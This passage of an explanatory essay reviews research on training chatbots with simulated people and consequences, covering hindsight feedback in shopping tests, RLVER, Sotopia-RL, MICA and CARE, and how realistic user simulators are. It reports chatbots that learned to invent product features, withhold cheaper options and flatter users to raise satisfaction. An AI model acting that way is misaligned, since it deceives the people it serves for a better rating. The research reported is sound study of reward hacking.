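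The experiments were about shopping, restaurants and online courses, not sensitive personal matters. In the shopping setting, a simulated customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose among three. The chatbot sees a table of prices and features that the customer can't see. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and compared the service of two shops, either right after the customer's decision or after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. The researchers measured how well the customer really did with a utility score:

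- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, for example, a customer who buys the more expensive one scores 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77.

When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. On a scale from −1 to 1, satisfaction ended at 0.97 and utility at −0.71. The model had learned to invent features. When asked for the cheapest 8K television, one model trained this way recommended a $1,010 set whose listing gave no resolution. With training on hindsight feedback, satisfaction ended at only 0.41, but utility reached 0.18. The restaurant and course settings showed the same pattern.

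They then tested two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Each participant got a requirement, asked a chatbot about the products by choosing from set questions, and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 twice, before and after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could return the product once they knew.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
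|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same before they learned the result, although one had served them much worse. This is good evidence that simulated consequences can train a model to serve real people better. The honesty also carried over somewhat to other subjects, though sycophancy hardly changed. On a test of whether models make up facts, the hindsight version got 52 percent right, compared with 41 percent before training and 38 percent after training on immediate feedback.

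However, the purchases were imaginary, and a table written by the researchers determined whether each one succeeded. Nobody has such a table for how an employee will react to a postponed review.

Hindsight can miss bad advice when the person never learns about the alternatives. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them. The customer got what he required and never learned about the cheaper one. A manager likewise never learns how the other choice would have gone. In another version of the training, simulated customers learned about all the options, and their satisfaction matched their utility more closely. A simulator can also show the alternatives for advice, because it can run the same case twice with different suggestions.

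### Rewarding a simulated person's mood

Other researchers have simulated conversations that are much closer to the manager's, but with a different reward. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, to support people who are upset. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, played each person from a profile that included a personality, a detailed history of the problem and a hidden wish for the conversation. After every reply, it worked out how the reply would make the character feel, changed an emotion score between 0 and 100, and wrote the character's next message. The reward was

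*r* = final emotion score / 100

so a character who ended the conversation at 80 earned the model 0.8. Wang and colleagues call this reward verifiable because each change follows from explicit reasoning about the character. But a language model does that reasoning, and a language model also wrote the profile, including which kinds of replies would raise or lower the character's mood.

Training raised the model's average score on the Sentient Benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model. The share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 percent. Performance in math and coding changed little.

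The benchmark and the training used the same character framework and the same emotion score, and DeepSeek-V3 played the characters in both. The test scenarios were new but drew on the same eight hidden wishes. The gain therefore shows that the model learned to improve the mood of these simulated characters, but it does not measure real outcomes.

In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the character wanted to hear that they were not at fault, and in another 57 the character wanted sincere praise. Others wanted advice or a critical analysis of their problem, so the model had to find out what each character wanted and provide it rather than flatter everyone. But this still encourages sycophancy toward people who want to be told they did nothing wrong. A manager who has avoided his employee since the funeral might feel much better after hearing that he did the right thing, but the simulation doesn't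 include the employee.

### Deciding which reply earned the reward

In *Sotopia-RL*, GPT-4o reads the finished conversation and gives each reply a share of the credit between 0 and 1. The reply's reward is this share multiplied by the conversation's final score, so a reply with a share of 0.8 in a conversation that scored 9 out of 10 earns 7.2. The method scores replies for progress toward the goal, effect on the relationship, and what they help the speaker find out, then combines the scores. The trained model scored 8.31 out of 10 for achieving its goals in the full set of social tasks and 7.17 in the hard ones, higher than earlier methods. But the paper notes that a misleading claim can help a speaker get a better deal in a negotiation. The goal score measures how well the model's own character did, so a high score doesn't mean that the other person is better off.

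Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, avoid dividing up a final score. A judge model tracks how much a simulated person still needs in three respects, namely understanding (*x*), comfort (*y*) and help in moving forward (*z*). Their distance from having all needs met is

φ = √(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²)

and a reply earns the amount by which it reduces φ. Suppose the bereaved employee starts at (3, 4, 0), which is a distance of 5. A reply that fully comforts her takes her to (3, 0, 0) and earns 2. MICA also gives each reply credit for later progress, slightly discounted. A question that achieves nothing by itself but makes that comforting reply possible on the next turn gets 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 in delayed credit. This could correct a fault of training on users' hearts, which made Meta's chatbot ask fewer questions.

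In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) change the criteria as the conversation goes on. Their method, CARE, uses a separate model to write a new scoring guide for each turn, with weights for the same three needs. In an invented example, a warm reply scores 0.9 for comfort, 0.3 for understanding and 0.2 for help in moving forward. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its total score is 0.65. Later, when the person wants to know what to do and the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the same reply scores only 0.37. The researchers trained the guide-writing model partly on 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. It learned to put most weight on comfort at the start and to shift toward understanding around the eighth turn.

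The table shows how each method changed Qwen2.5-7B's scores. The last-column figures for RLVER and all the figures for CARE come from Huang and colleagues, who used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge.

| Method | Test that resembles the training | Another test of emotional skill |
|---|---|---|
| RLVER | Sentient Benchmark, 13.3 to 79.2 | EQ-Bench 3, 42.5 to 44.2 |
| MICA | EMPA, 15.7 to 58.2 | EQ-Bench, 54.5 to 55.8 |
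| CARE, added to RLVER | Sentient Benchmark, 9.1 to 91.4 | EQ-Bench 3, 42.5 to 55.9 |

Most of the gain disappears on tests that differ from the training. RLVER also scored lower, between 47 and 65, on its own benchmark with other judges, but still far above the untrained model. Some skills seem to transfer, however. When Huang and colleagues reproduced MICA, it scored 79 on the Sentient Benchmark, which comes from a different group, and 51.5 on EQ-Bench 3.

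Fifteen people with a background in psychology also chose the best of three replies without knowing which model had written each. They preferred CARE's reply 51.5 percent of the time, RLVER's 24.6 percent and MICA's 23.9 percent. MICA had beaten RLVER by 32 points on the Sentient Benchmark and 26 on EMPA, but the annotators chose their replies about equally often. Perhaps single replies don't show what MICA does well over a whole conversation, or perhaps the simulated users favored replies for qualities that people don't value. In either case, the annotators judged only as observers, so their choices don't show how the replies would affect the person receiving them.

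### Whether a simulator can teach anything new

There is an obvious objection to all of this. The simulator learned about people from text, much of it the same text that the chatbot learned from. It has never met a bereaved employee, so it has no new facts about one to offer. Information theory supports the objection with a result called the data processing inequality. If the simulator knows people only through text, and the chatbot learns only from the simulator, then

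information about people in the chatbot ≤ information about people in the text

and no amount of simulated practice can change that.

The objection is right about facts, but practice can still be useful. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, yet AlphaZero became much stronger by playing against itself and learning what those rules implied. Similarly, people planning a difficult conversation can imagine the reply and realize that their opening line is a mistake.

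Suppose a chatbot has learned from text that half of bereaved employees want to discuss work now and half want to wait. The right choice turns out well 80 percent of the time and the wrong one 40 percent. If the manager picks without asking her, the chance of a good result is 60 percent. If he asks, and her answer reveals what she wants 90 percent of the time, it is

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%

Every number was already in the text, but a model that imitates advisers who seldom suggest asking would not suggest it either. Practice against a simulator based on those numbers would reward the model for suggesting it. Language models seem to have room for this kind of improvement, since in tests with branching stories they were much better at recognizing good remarks than at choosing them.

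The most direct evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who repeated the shopping experiment with the chatbot's own model, Llama-2-7B, predicting what happened after each purchase. Utility reached 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the much larger simulator and −0.71 with immediate feedback. A model can therefore improve by training on consequences it predicts itself. However, the larger model apparently still compared the shops, and the product table again supplied the facts. The experiment shows that practice works when the simulator has the relevant facts, but it is unclear whether a simulator would have them for grief.

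### A simulator trained on confounded records

Practice can also make a model worse. Suppose a simulator has learned the invented records of 1,000 managers perfectly but has no information about trust, the confounder in them. It will produce a good result in 70 percent of direct conversations and 50 percent of postponed ones, although postponing is the better choice, with a true success rate of 65 percent against 55 percent for direct conversations.

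Now consider a chatbot that starts by copying the managers and recommends each option half the time. Reinforcement learning will move it toward always recommending the direct conversation:

| | Success in the simulator | Success with real employees |
|---|---|---|
| Before training (half direct, half postponed) | 60% | 60% |
| After training (always direct) | 70% | 55% |

By the developer's measure, the chatbot improves by ten points, but it actually does worse now than the managers it copied. The reward rises while the real benefit falls, even without any flattery. More practice can't reveal the error. Hindsight can't either, because it stops the chatbot from influencing the prediction but doesn't make the prediction right.

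The developer can avoid this by having the simulator set how much the employee trusts her manager before the chatbot gives any advice, and then keeping that fixed. If half of the simulated employees have high trust, and the simulator has learned how each group responds, it will produce the correct 55 and 65 percent. Profiles like those in RLVER, which a model writes before the conversation begins, already fix whatever facts they contain. But the developer has to know that trust matters. If a profile doesn't mention trust, the simulator may infer it from the manager's directness, much as GPT-4o mini inferred from a high price that competing products must cost more too.

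### How closely simulated people resemble real ones

Even a simulator without this flaw has to react as people do, and simulated shoppers can come close. Liang and colleagues gave 30 people each of ten scenarios. The model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten and took the same action as people 95 percent of the time. But the shoppers had a stated requirement and a short list of products, so there was little room for people to differ.

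In less restricted tasks, simulated people differ noticeably from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks and found that the simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did. More capable models were not necessarily more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks, including behavior that the simulators made up.

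Simulated people in distress seem to be too easy to help. According to *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026), existing simulators mostly portray cooperative people and leave out those who resist advice or reveal little. The paper's own simulator, trained on data from Reddit support groups, shows more varied behavior. Participants in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) found a simulated client's worries relatable, but the client lacked the ambiguity, resistance and irregularity of real distress. Most people who post in support groups have decided to ask for help, so even the Reddit data may include too few people like an employee who answers "I'm fine" and changes the subject.

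Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *When Clients Stop Following* that many simulated counseling clients resist at first but agree with the counselor after a few turns, so a smooth and superficially warm model scores as if it were making progress. The researchers built a client that decides whether to resist by checking the counselor's reply against a set of beliefs, such as an expectation that others will judge her. Four experts in cognitive behavioral therapy rated its resistance as fairly believable, at 3.4 to 4.1 out of 5 depending on the model behind it, and agreed with its predicted changes of emotion 74 to 81 percent of the time. These ratings are some evidence that the client is realistic, but nobody compared its reactions with those of particular real clients.

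Training with more difficult simulated people can also produce a worse model. Wang and colleagues tried a more reserved character, who accepted 33 percent of the model's attempts at support, compared with 52 percent for an easier character. A model trained with the reserved character scored 66.4 on the benchmark, while one trained with the easier character scored 79.2. It scored lower even when the test used the reserved character, at 44.7 against 59.6. They suggest that a weak model gets too little encouragement from a reserved character to learn what works. A developer might therefore start with easy characters and add difficult ones later, as people who train counselors often do.

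### From simulated people to real ones

The most useful test of a simulator is whether people prefer a model trained with it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same, including the models that judged the conversations. One simulator was an ordinary language model told to act like a user, and another was trained on real users' messages from WildChat. Then 283 people talked with the resulting assistants and chose between them.

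| Comparison | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing model, against the untrained assistant | 51% |
| Trained with the model of real users, against the untrained assistant | 58% |
| Trained with the model of real users, against the one trained with the role-playing model | 57% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing model earned higher and higher rewards in training, but people liked it no better than the untrained one. Giving the role-playing model varied personalities improved the assistant's results on an automatic test, but not enough to match the assistant trained with a model of real users. A larger role-playing model brought no clear improvement, while a larger model of real users raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 68 to 75 percent on the automatic test.

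This fits the circularity objection quite well. Role-playing produced no improvement that people noticed, but using records of how people actually answer chatbots did. However, the participants made general requests and expressed preferences. The evidence for RLVER and MICA comes only from simulated users and written tests, and the evidence for CARE also includes the 15 annotators' judgments, so it is unknown whether a grieving person would benefit from talking to any of these models.

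WildChat also can't supply the most important records for the manager's problem, because it shows how users reply to a chatbot and not how their employees fare afterwards. A developer would need some real outcomes, though perhaps not very many if it used them only to check the simulator. To find out that postponing succeeds 65 percent of the time and directness 55 percent, by the same statistical standards as before, it would need

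(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.10² ≈ 372

managers for each option. That would be enough to discover that the simulator ranks the two options the wrong way round on average, though not to check its predictions for each kind of employee. The developer would have to assign the advice at random. If it only asked managers what they had chosen and how it went, trust would distort the answers just as it distorted the records, and the faulty simulator would appear to be exactly right.
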